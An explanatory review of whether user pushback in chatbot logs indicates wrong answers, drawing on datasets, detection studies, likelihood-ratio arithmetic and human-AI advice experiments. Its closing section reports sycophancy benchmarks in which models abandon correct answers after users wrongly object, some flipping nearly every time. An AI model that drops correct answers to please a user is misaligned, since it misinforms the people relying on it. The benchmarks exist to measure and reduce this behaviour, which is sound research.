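# User pushback in follow-up turns as a noisy signal of answer correctness

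## What is user pushback, and how is it found in chat logs?

User pushback is a message in which a user doubts, disputes or rejects the chatbot's last answer, or insists on a contrary view. It is one kind of follow-up turn, which is any message a user sends after the first. Chatbot companies hold huge numbers of follow-up turns, and researchers have proposed training models on them because a complaint often indicates a bad answer. But users make mistakes too, so a message like "that's wrong" doesn't prove that the answer was wrong.

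Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900, the chatbot answers 29, and the user replies "That's wrong." The user is right. February 1900 had 28 days, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If the chatbot instead answers 28, a user who remembers only that every fourth year is a leap year may send the same reply. A developer who trains the model by treating both replies as evidence of a wrong answer will correct an error in the first case but push the model away from a right answer in the second.

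Crossing the state of the answer with the behavior of the user gives four cells:

| | User pushes back | User does not push back |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is wrong** | Valid pushback | Error passes without complaint |
| **Answer is right** | Mistaken pushback | Right answer stands |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that draw pushback, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that do. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. If it is 1, users object to right and wrong answers at the same rate, and pushback carries no information about correctness. Pushback that also supplies what the user believes is the right answer ("That's wrong, it was 29") is a correction, which can be valid or mistaken like any other pushback.

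### Where follow-up turns fit into training

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text by training on a vast body of writing, a stage called pretraining. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual next steps. Developers fine-tune the model on supervised examples, which are prompts paired with good answers to imitate, and many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the usual Bradley–Terry formulation, answer A with score *r*(A) beats answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), and training adjusts the scores to make the preferred answers likely to win. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model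 scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves.

Human comparisons are expensive to collect. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, argue that paid annotation cannot scale, while ordinary conversations contain judgments for free. New feedback also keeps arriving as models and their users change. They ran an automatic extractor over a public log of a million conversations, and it returned 173,859 pieces of feedback.

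A complaint is still an awkward training label because it marks one answer as bad without offering a better one for comparison. When users repeat their question, Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest assuming that the chatbot's second attempt is better than its first and treating the two as a preference pair. If the first attempt was right and the chatbot then gave in to the user, the pair ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

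### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback into five types, four of them negative. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in the log and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Feedback appeared 101 times, in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

| Type | Typical wording | Cases | Does it dispute correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | Seldom; mostly restates the request |
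| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 | Often, though it may only state a new wish |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Yes |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | Only if it expresses doubt; a request for more detail does not |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 | No |

Only 31 of the 101 cases fall into the two types that point out an error, and even those mix disputes about fact with disputes about what the user wanted. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, classify this as feedback with a correction, though the first recipe contained no error. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece of negative feedback would apply to every user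 who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% would. A human reviewer checked 165 of these verdicts and agreed with 86.1%. So about half of what an extractor labels as negative feedback concerns one person's preferences, and a model trained to treat it as evidence of error would learn to treat good answers as bad.

A newer scheme, from Biswas and Lin (2026) in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, is better suited to studying correctness. They first check whether the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and whether the user engaged with it. If both are true, they classify the reply as accepting, checking ("What is your source?"), or challenging (asserting an error or proposing a different answer). Checking and challenging together come close to pushback, although a user can ask for a source without doubting the answer.

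### The public logs and their users

Nearly all open research on the subject draws on two collections. For one of them, WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their transcripts published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. The chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and links to them circulated on Reddit, so the researchers expect that people who work in IT are overrepresented among the users. About 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange. In a sample of 1,000 English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing, compared with 6.3% for factual information and 6.1% for mathematics. Much of the pushback in WildChat therefore concerns drafts and stories, which have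 no right answer.

For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, on a website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was weak even then. The paper describes most of the users as hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Someone testing a chatbot may tell it that it is wrong just to see how it responds, and there is no way to distinguish that reply from a sincere one in the log.

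A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period and excludes conversations from September 2024 onward to avoid traffic that is not real conversation. Biswas and Lin keep the later months and use only English-language conversations from the United States.

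### How often users object

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model, a language model that grades answers or labels messages, to sort 10,000 follow-up turns from WildChat. The model labeled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample the authors read by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Praise is so rare that developers can hardly rely on it to find examples of good answers.

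Biswas and Lin reach a similar figure by a different method. In their WildChat data, two thirds of user replies engage with a checkable claim, and 25.2% of those check or challenge it, which is about 17% of all replies. In ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users chose to share publicly, checks and challenges make up 30.3% of the replies that engage with a claim and about 24% of all replies. A user who has just challenged an answer challenges the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a user who has just accepted one. Most of that gap reflects differences between conversations. Because objections cluster in this way, a set of complaints may come from far fewer independent judges than its size suggests.

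Some reported figures are much higher, but they depend on a broader definition. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every follow-up turn in 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages from WildChat. They count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback. That is reasonable for a study of user satisfaction, but such a request is little evidence of whether the plot was wrong. They also took their LMSYS conversations from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback.

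A user's silence is harder to interpret than a complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It flagged 62,557, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Part of the reason is that users who leave after one answer send no follow-up in which they could complain. Among flagged conversations with more than one exchange, the silent share was 50%. "Failure" here also covers answers that missed the user's goal, so 50% is only a rough guide to how many wrong answers escape pushback, but it does show that silence can't be read as approval.

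Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This second result is weak evidence about users, because the test used single exchanges and no real person saw the new answers.

### How a judge model detects feedback, and how well

A million conversations are impractical to read by hand, so researchers use a judge model to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, descriptions of the five types and a conversation, and asked it to copy out any of the user's words that contained feedback and name the type. A script then discarded copied text that did not appear in the conversation. On the hand-labeled conversations, 58 of the 134 passages the method returned were correct, which gives a precision (the share of flagged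 passages that really are feedback) of 0.43. Its recall (the share of real feedback that it flagged) was 0.58. The method never predicted the type that covers a bare "that's wrong."

Human readers also disagree, which limits how well any detector can score. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When a second annotator relabeled part of the 2024 sample, kappa was 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. Liu and colleagues report 0.70 on the same question, and 0.60 when annotators also had to pick the type of feedback.

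Liu and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which GPT-4o-mini had to label every follow-up turn of a whole conversation. Their new prompt, which included worked examples, gave 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall. The older prompt from Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave higher precision (76.0%) but lower recall (27.0%). With either prompt, the detector missed roughly two thirds of the feedback or more. By the paper's counts, 271 of some 430 annotated user messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have given about the same precision as the new prompt.

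Detectors from 2026 appear better, although no one has tested them as thoroughly. Biswas and Lin used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer open model, and had one person review 200 replies from each category without seeing the model's labels. Precision was 0.92 for challenging and 0.89 for checking. They did not measure recall, and no second person coded the same replies. Peng and colleagues used the larger gpt-oss-120b, inspected 200 cases, and described its accuracy on positive and negative messages as high, but gave no figure. Potts and Sudhof found that agreement between models depends on the procedure. When two frontier models judged failures directly from the transcripts, their kappa was 0.62. It rose to 0.84 when models first tagged each turn with simple signals, such as the user expressing frustration, and the judges then worked from the tags alone. Kappa here measures only agreement between the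 two models, which could both be wrong about the same conversations.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a user pushed back, which determines the reply's column in the four-cell table. Biswas and Lin label a reply as challenging whether or not the user is right, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining about justified refusals. In those cases, the judge model had classified the message correctly, but the user was wrong.

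Errors in detecting pushback add to the errors users make when they push back. Suppose, for illustration, that three quarters of genuine pushback is valid. If a detector's precision is 0.92, about 69% of the replies it flags will be valid pushback. At a precision of 0.6, the share drops to 45%, so a developer who trusts the flags will mostly penalize answers that drew no valid complaint.

Missed pushback does damage as well, because it ends up among the silent cases. Let *h* be the true hit rate and *a* the true false-alarm rate. Let *d* be the detector's recall and *f* the share of replies without pushback that it flags by mistake. If the detector errs equally often on right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio that a researcher observes is

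(*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)) / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

If users object to 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, the true ratio is 6. With a detector that has a recall of 0.36 and a mistaken-flag rate of 0.05, the observed ratio is about 2.2. The detector's errors alone hide most of the difference between users' reactions to right and wrong answers.

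## How often are users wrong when they say the model is wrong?

That depends on the model as much as on its users. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of its answers that are right, and let *h* and *a* be the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A share 1 − *p* of all answers is wrong, and users push back on a fraction *h* of those, so valid pushback follows (1 − *p*)*h* of all answers. Mistaken pushback follows *pa* of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the valid pushback by all pushback:

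P(answer was wrong, given pushback) = (1 − *p*)*h* / ((1 − *p*)*h* + *pa*).

The remainder is the share of pushback that is mistaken.

Take an invented example. Users object to 40% of wrong answers and to 5% of right ones, which would make them rather good critics. Out of every 1,000 answers, a developer would then collect the following:

| Model's accuracy | Valid pushback | Mistaken pushback | Mistaken share |
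|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 23% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 53% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 86% |

The users are equally perceptive in every row, but a better model makes fewer errors for them to catch and gives more right answers for them to object to. Their pushback therefore becomes a worse signal as the model improves, so a developer who had some success training an early model on complaints can't assume the same method will work on its successor.

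The rule is easier to use with odds. Once a user pushes back, the odds that the answer was wrong are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *h*/*a*. The ratio in the example is 8, so half of all pushback is mistaken when right answers outnumber wrong ones by 8 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 89%. If the model were 98% accurate, the ratio would have to be 441 for only 10% of pushback to be mistaken. With a hit rate of 40%, users would then have to object to fewer than one in a thousand right answers.

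In reality the two rates would not stay fixed. A stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower the hit rate. Users who have come to trust a model may object less often to its right answers, which would lower the false-alarm rate. They may also bring it harder questions, so that its accuracy in use improves more slowly than its test scores. But in the example, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to below 1% to keep the mistaken share at 53% as accuracy rises from 90% to 98%.

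### Pushback in real conversations

A likelihood ratio of 8 looks optimistic given the evidence from chat logs. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) studied how WildChat users respond when the assistant clearly challenges or explicitly endorses something they have asserted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the assistant's stance without seeing the user's next message, and GPT-6.1 Sol then judged whether that message was pushback. The main sample contains 855 challenges and 922 endorsements that users replied to, from conversations between April 2023 and July 2025.

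Users pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. A user can object even to an endorsement, for example because of a caveat attached to it. Huang also had a judge model rate whether the assistant's position was correct. That position was the assistant's disagreement in a challenge, and the user's claim that the assistant had accepted in an endorsement.

| | Pushback when the assistant was rated correct | Pushback when it was rated incorrect | Likelihood ratio |
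|---|---|---|---|
| After a challenge | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| After an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |

These ratios are close to 1. If a developer thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, learning that the user objected raises that estimate to about 12% when the assistant had challenged the user, and to about 16% when it had agreed with them. Users objected to correct challenges more often than to incorrect endorsements, so the assistant's disagreement with the user predicted pushback better than its correctness did.

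Both overall rates are close to the rates for correct positions, which implies that the judge rated about three quarters of the challenges and four fifths of the endorsements correct. Given those shares, a rough estimate is that 70% of the pushback in each group was mistaken.

There are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Huang selected clear, explicit challenges by taking the top 0.6% of candidates from an automatic ranking. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users pushed back only 8–10% of the time. The stances weren't randomly assigned, so challenges and endorsements also differ in topic and period. The main sample leaves out people who closed the chat instead of replying, which was slightly more common after a challenge.

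The correctness ratings are the least reliable part of this comparison, which Huang did not plan in advance. The ratings came from a model, and "incorrect" often meant that the assistant's objection or refusal was unwarranted, even if it had made no factual error. Judge errors of this kind tend to make the two groups look more alike and pull the likelihood ratio toward 1. When Claude Opus 5.5 rated 150 of the challenges again, its agreement with the original judge was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), and the gap between the groups widened. Users had pushed back on 14% of the challenges that Opus rated correct and 27% of those it rated incorrect, a ratio of about 1.9. At that ratio, pushback would raise a 10% probability that the assistant was wrong to about 18%. But this estimate is based on only about 28 cases of pushback.

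Sampling error also makes the ratio quite uncertain. Huang's confidence intervals are compatible with a ratio from about 0.9 to 1.7 after challenges and from about 1.1 to 2.6 after endorsements. The Opus ratings are compatible with a ratio of almost 4. Even a ratio of 4 would raise the probability that an answer is wrong only from 10% to 31%, so most pushback against a model that is 90% accurate would still be mistaken. The pushback detector's errors add further uncertainty.

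### Simulated users give a rosier picture

Huang mainly wanted to compare these people with language models playing users. Researchers often test chatbots with such simulated users because they are cheap and available in any number. Huang gave each simulator the conversation up to the same point and asked it to write the next message.

The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, was more likely to push back when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant had challenged the user's view, the simulator objected to 21.1% of the positions rated correct and 48.8% of those rated incorrect. When the assistant had endorsed the user's view, it objected to 16.2% and 58.1%. The simulator was thus about 2.3 times as likely to object to an incorrect position as to a correct one after challenges, and 3.6 times as likely after endorsements, compared with 1.2 and 1.7 times for real users. Its overall rate of pushback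 was 27.1% after both challenges and endorsements, whereas real users objected much more often after challenges.

When simulating a user, the simulator sometimes disputes claims that the real user made. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the horizon takes forever while the hole evaporates in finite time. The assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator replied that the infinite time was an artifact of the coordinate system. A model reread 20 conversations in which the simulator had disputed the assistant's agreement with the user, and found that the simulator had corrected the user's own claim in 10 of them. No real user had done so.

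Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to real users in one respect, objecting more after challenges than after endorsements. But they pushed back far more often than people do, and they too objected more when the assistant was wrong. Huang also told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown. With that instruction, the average gap between its reactions to incorrect and correct positions shrank from 41 percentage points to 31, still several times the gap among real users.

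The model that rated correctness comes from the same family as Luna, so the two may tend to give the same answers, including wrong ones. Still, simulated complaints of this sort carry more information about correctness than real ones do, so they are an easier test of a training method than complaints from real users.

### Tasks where the user can check the answer

Users who push back are more often right when they can see everything they need to judge the answer. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), for example, a student asked for the mean of a set of scores, was told 11, and replied "isnt it 12.167?"

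The student was right, as a calculator would confirm. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* presents this exchange as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such corrections are.

Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) measured how often user feedback was wrong in *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*. A semantic parser translates a question into a formal query that a computer can run. Their system turned its query back into plain English, and crowdworkers compared that restatement with the original question and wrote a correction if the two didn't match. The researchers already had the correct query for every question, so they could tell which of the 4,321 pieces of feedback were justified. In about 4% of all feedback, workers rejected a correct query, and in about 1% they accepted an incorrect one.

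Those percentages are shares of all feedback, so converting them to a false-alarm rate and a miss rate requires the share of queries that were correct. If that share was 20%, the workers rejected a fifth of the correct queries (4 out of every 20) and caught nearly 99% of the incorrect ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 5. Fewer than 5% of their rejections would have been mistaken, but only because the parser was so often wrong. If the parser had been right 95% of the time, workers with the same error rates would have been mistaken in about 79% of their rejections. The instructions may also have encouraged needless objections, since they had workers write as if correcting someone who had misunderstood them.

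Labutov and colleagues found that workers missed more errors when the query was complex, but wrongly rejected correct answers at about the same rate regardless of complexity. If chatbot users behave like these workers, they will object to a smaller share of wrong answers on harder questions but to about the same share of correct ones. The likelihood ratio will then be lower, so pushback will be weaker evidence of an error.

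Noticing an error is also easier than explaining it. Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024), in *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, asked people with little or no programming experience to get working code out of GPT-3.5. They used only problems that the model got wrong on its first attempt, so every initial objection was valid. The ten participants who used an ordinary chat offered corrections in 52% of the conversations about SQL, a language for querying databases, and in 66% of those about Python. Only 38% of the SQL corrections and 42% of the Python corrections accurately described what needed fixing.

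Another ten participants used a version that explained the code in plain language and showed the result of running it. In Python, where they could compare that result with the expected output, they offered corrections in 97% of conversations. The accuracy of their corrections rose by 22 percentage points to about 64% in Python, and by 14 points to about 53% in SQL. Even in Python, more than a third of the corrections still missed the problem, so a training method that copies users' proposed fixes would pick up many new mistakes, while one that uses a complaint only as a sign of error could learn from all of these messages. The experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate, because participants never started from correct code.

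### When people overrule a correct model

Chat logs rarely include the correct answers, but experiments on AI advice do, and they also record whether people accept or overrule the advice. These experiments therefore show how often people are right when they overrule the model. Overruling is not the same as pushback, since a person can ignore an answer without complaining, but both usually start with the belief that the model is wrong.

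*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) recruited online workers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from a chatbot running GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The paper examined questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 trials on its own but that a person using it got wrong. In 36% of these failed conversations with GPT-4o, and 23% with Llama, the model had given the right answer and the person submitted a different one.

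Most of the other failures began with the participant's question. Participants often left out information the chatbot needed when they rephrased the original question, and it then gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. The 36% is therefore a share of failures, not a false-alarm rate. Overall, the chatbot helped participants. When they had first answered alone, its help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong. Participants also sometimes overruled the chatbot correctly, especially when it ran on Llama, which made more mistakes.

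Two studies from 2026 report enough data to calculate a likelihood ratio. In one of them, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time, according to three automotive experts. Participants overruled 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and 68% of their overrides were mistaken.

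Mishra and colleagues also varied how much detail participants saw. People who got the most, including written explanations and separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, overruled right advice less often than people who saw only a verdict (23% against 32%), but they also overruled wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). The extra detail made them more willing to agree, with little sign that it made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

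*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during a colonoscopy and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's advice, they rejected the advice in 66% of cases where it was correct and 80% of cases where it was wrong. Once a person and the AI disagreed, rejection was only 1.2 times as likely when the advice was wrong as when it was correct, so it carried almost no information about whether the AI was right.

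The disagreement itself was more informative, because people disagreed with wrong advice more often than with right advice. Across all cases, including those where person and AI agreed from the start, people rejected roughly 45% of the wrong advice and 18% of the right advice, a ratio of about 2.5. Even so, about 57% of the rejections were mistaken. Many chatbot users are less able to judge an answer than these participants were, because they ask when they have no answer of their own to compare it with.

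| Source of the rejections | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Likelihood ratio | A 10% suspicion of error becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, after challenges | 24% | 19% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Huang, after endorsements | 12% | 7% | 1.7 | 16% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 39% | 28% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Berger and colleagues, all cases | 45% | 18% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Invented example | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

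The rows do not estimate the same quantity, because the tasks have little in common and the experiments measure decisions while Huang measures messages. Still, none of the measured ratios is close to 8.

Berger and colleagues found that an independent opinion was somewhat more informative than the reaction of someone defending an earlier judgment. They settled each disagreement with the judgment of a second person who had not seen the AI's recommendation. When the AI was right, the second person sided against it in 29% of cases, compared with 66% for the original participants. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 47% and 80%. The second person was therefore 1.6 times as likely to side against the AI when it was wrong as when it was right, while the original participants were 1.2 times as likely.

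### Doctors and other experts

Trained professionals also ignore sound advice from models. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics of a language model that read clinicians' notes and raised a red alert when it detected a potentially harmful decision. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. Experts gave only 82 alerts a lower rating, so at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians ignored were sound. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

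These clinicians hadn't asked for advice, and a typical consultation lasted 11 minutes, so some may have dismissed alerts without considering them. A chatbot user who complains, by contrast, has read at least part of the answer.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors had not asked for the AI's recommendations but had to make a decision on every image. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 cases, and they rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of those. Their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of the 104. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so at most 68% of the rejections were mistaken. Professors were right in 42% of their rejections, senior residents in 47% and junior residents in 17%.

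Other studies suggest that expertise can make people too quick to dismiss good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with lay participants on questions about teaching. In three of the conditions with AI suggestions, tutors gave wrong answers despite a correct suggestion more often than lay participants did. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for signs of disease in the esophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to drop a correct first diagnosis even though the AI had suggested the same one.

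How often users reject a wrong answer also depends on how the model presents it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice from GPT-4 in different formats. When GPT-4 offered a single diagnosis and it was wrong, the radiologists overruled it in about 70–75% of cases. When it listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, they departed from that one in only 20–37%. A hit rate measured with one answer format may therefore not carry over to another.

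The rate of mistaken rejection varies across settings. Quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) failed to take correct AI advice in 3.9% of their opportunities to do so, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 46 of 315 quiz conversations (14.6%).

### Why users reject right answers

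Users sometimes push back mistakenly because they have changed the request, or phrased it badly and noticed only on reading the answer, rather than because they dispute a fact. Huang found that real users said the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") in 5.7% of their replies to a challenge and 2.8% of their replies to an endorsement. Huang kept these replies separate from pushback, but a cruder detector might count them as pushback. The incomplete questions in *ChatBench* show how such complaints can arise. If a user leaves out a number, the model may correctly answer the question as typed and still give the user the wrong result. Penalizing that answer would teach the model little about the facts, although it might usefully teach it to ask what the user meant.

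Users also reject correct answers because they misread them. The crowdworkers who rejected correct queries could see both the question and its restatement, and needed no outside knowledge to compare them. Their mistakes could have come from haste or an awkwardly worded restatement, but hardly from a false belief about the world. Users may also conclude that an answer is wrong because they can't follow it. The novice programmers in Yan and colleagues' experiment, for example, struggled with explanations that mentioned terms such as "recursion".

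Some users object only to test the model. Others may know the subject and be looking for real errors, so their pushback would be stronger evidence of an error than most.

Sincere disputes often come from false beliefs. Some are mistakes made on the spot, as when some of Yan and colleagues' participants worked through a program in their heads, got the arithmetic wrong and sent the model faulty corrections. Others are misconceptions the user has held for years, such as the belief that every fourth year is a leap year.

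Some users object because they believe something that used to be true. Someone who learned at school that there are nine planets may reject a chatbot's answer of eight, although astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. The model can also be out of date, because its training data includes little about events after a certain date, so a user who objects may have newer information. A judge model used to sort pushback may have the same gap and mark the outdated answer correct. A judge that is newer than the conversation can mark an old answer wrong because the facts have since changed.

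Finally, users may reject an answer because they dislike it, or because it fails their own test of what counts as true. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI should behave. Nearly half asked for truthfulness, but some meant answers with sources, some meant expert opinion, and others wanted unpopular views. Two users can therefore judge the same accurate answer by incompatible standards.

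In Huang's data, users pushed back on 19.3% of the challenges and 7.2% of the endorsements that the judge rated correct. Annoyance at being contradicted could explain that gap, but so could sincere belief in something false, and the text of a complaint often doesn't show which.

Mistaken pushback is a bigger problem for training when many users make the same mistake. Slips and misreadings are scattered across many questions, so justified complaints can stand out if enough people see the same answer. But popular misconceptions and widely disliked facts draw the same mistaken objection repeatedly. Collecting more pushback on those questions makes the wrong label look better supported, and statistical corrections that treat users' errors as independent will not fix the label.

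## What do models do when a correct answer is challenged?

When a user wrongly challenges a correct answer, a chatbot can keep the answer or replace it with a wrong one. Models differ widely in how often they switch. On one set of questions, a user's wrong suggestion led one model to abandon 4% of its correct answers and another to abandon all of them. This matters for training because the chat log includes the model's reaction along with the user's complaint, but has no label showing which of the model's two answers was right.

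### Flip rate, update rate and selectivity

The flip rate, *F*, is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after pushback. The update rate, *U*, is the share of initially wrong answers that it repairs after a valid correction:

*F* = P(second answer is wrong, given that the first was right and the user pushed back)

*U* = P(second answer is right, given that the first was wrong and the user supplied the right one)

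Selectivity compares the two when the user names an answer in both cases:

*S* = *U* − *F*(wrong suggestion)

A model can achieve a low flip rate by ignoring its users. If it never changes an answer, *F* and *U* are both 0, and it keeps all its errors. If it always adopts the user's answer, both rates are 1. Selectivity is zero in either case, because the model's reaction doesn't depend on whether the user is right. Very different pairs of rates can also produce the same positive selectivity, so studies need to report both rates alongside it.

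Pushback such as "that's wrong" names no answer, so a model that accepts it still has to find a better one. Call the share of wrong answers that become right after such a bare challenge the repair rate, *R*. If a user challenges every answer from a model with accuracy *p*, the accuracy afterwards is

*p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*R*.

If a model corrects a share *R* of its wrong answers when challenged and abandons a share *F* of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if *R*/*F* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its initial accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones to keep its accuracy unchanged. When every answer is challenged, a fall in accuracy is partly due to a good model having many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

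### The first experiments

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), an influential early study, tested five AI assistants. In such experiments, researchers typically challenge an answer with words like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) reviews several of these experiments and reports that chat models dropped 10–80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

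In the FlipFlop experiment, also from 2023, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. After a plain "Are you sure?", the models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that average accuracy fell by 17%. The 46% includes changes to wrong answers, so it is not a flip rate in the sense used here.

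*SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) gave three models mathematical and medical questions, then challenged their answers with rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to one with a citation. It called a change from wrong to right "progressive" and a change from right to wrong "regressive". Answers changed in about 58% of cases, and *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark of the same behavior, notes that most of these changes were progressive. The 58% reported as sycophancy therefore consists largely of models accepting valid corrections. However, a model that accepted every rebuttal would also produce many progressive changes, so the split is informative only alongside the number of answers that were right and wrong at the start.

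### Ten models on the same questions

In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) measured both rates with SycoBench-600, a benchmark of 600 four-option questions. If the model's first answer was right, a simulated user expressed doubt, claimed that an authority disagreed, or proposed a specific wrong option. Each of these challenges directly followed the first answer, not an earlier challenge. If the first answer was wrong, the user proposed the right option. Every message had three phrasings. The researchers reanalyzed published logs for seven models and ran three small open models themselves. The table shows results for seven of these ten models.

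| Model | First answer right | Flip rate after a wrong suggestion | Update rate | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
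| Gemma3-4B | 65.1% | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly the same selectivity but behaved quite differently. Gemini rarely accepted a wrong suggestion but also rejected about two in five valid corrections, while Claude accepted almost every valid correction and nearly half of the wrong suggestions. GPT-4o-mini accepted wrong suggestions least often, but it also kept most of its errors after a valid correction. SmolLM3-3B switched to whatever option the user named.

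Gemma3-4B did worse than a model that ignored user advice. It was more likely to abandon a correct answer after bad advice than to accept good advice. Its response also depended heavily on wording. It either changed its answer after all three phrasings of a valid correction or kept it after all three on only 7.8% of the questions.

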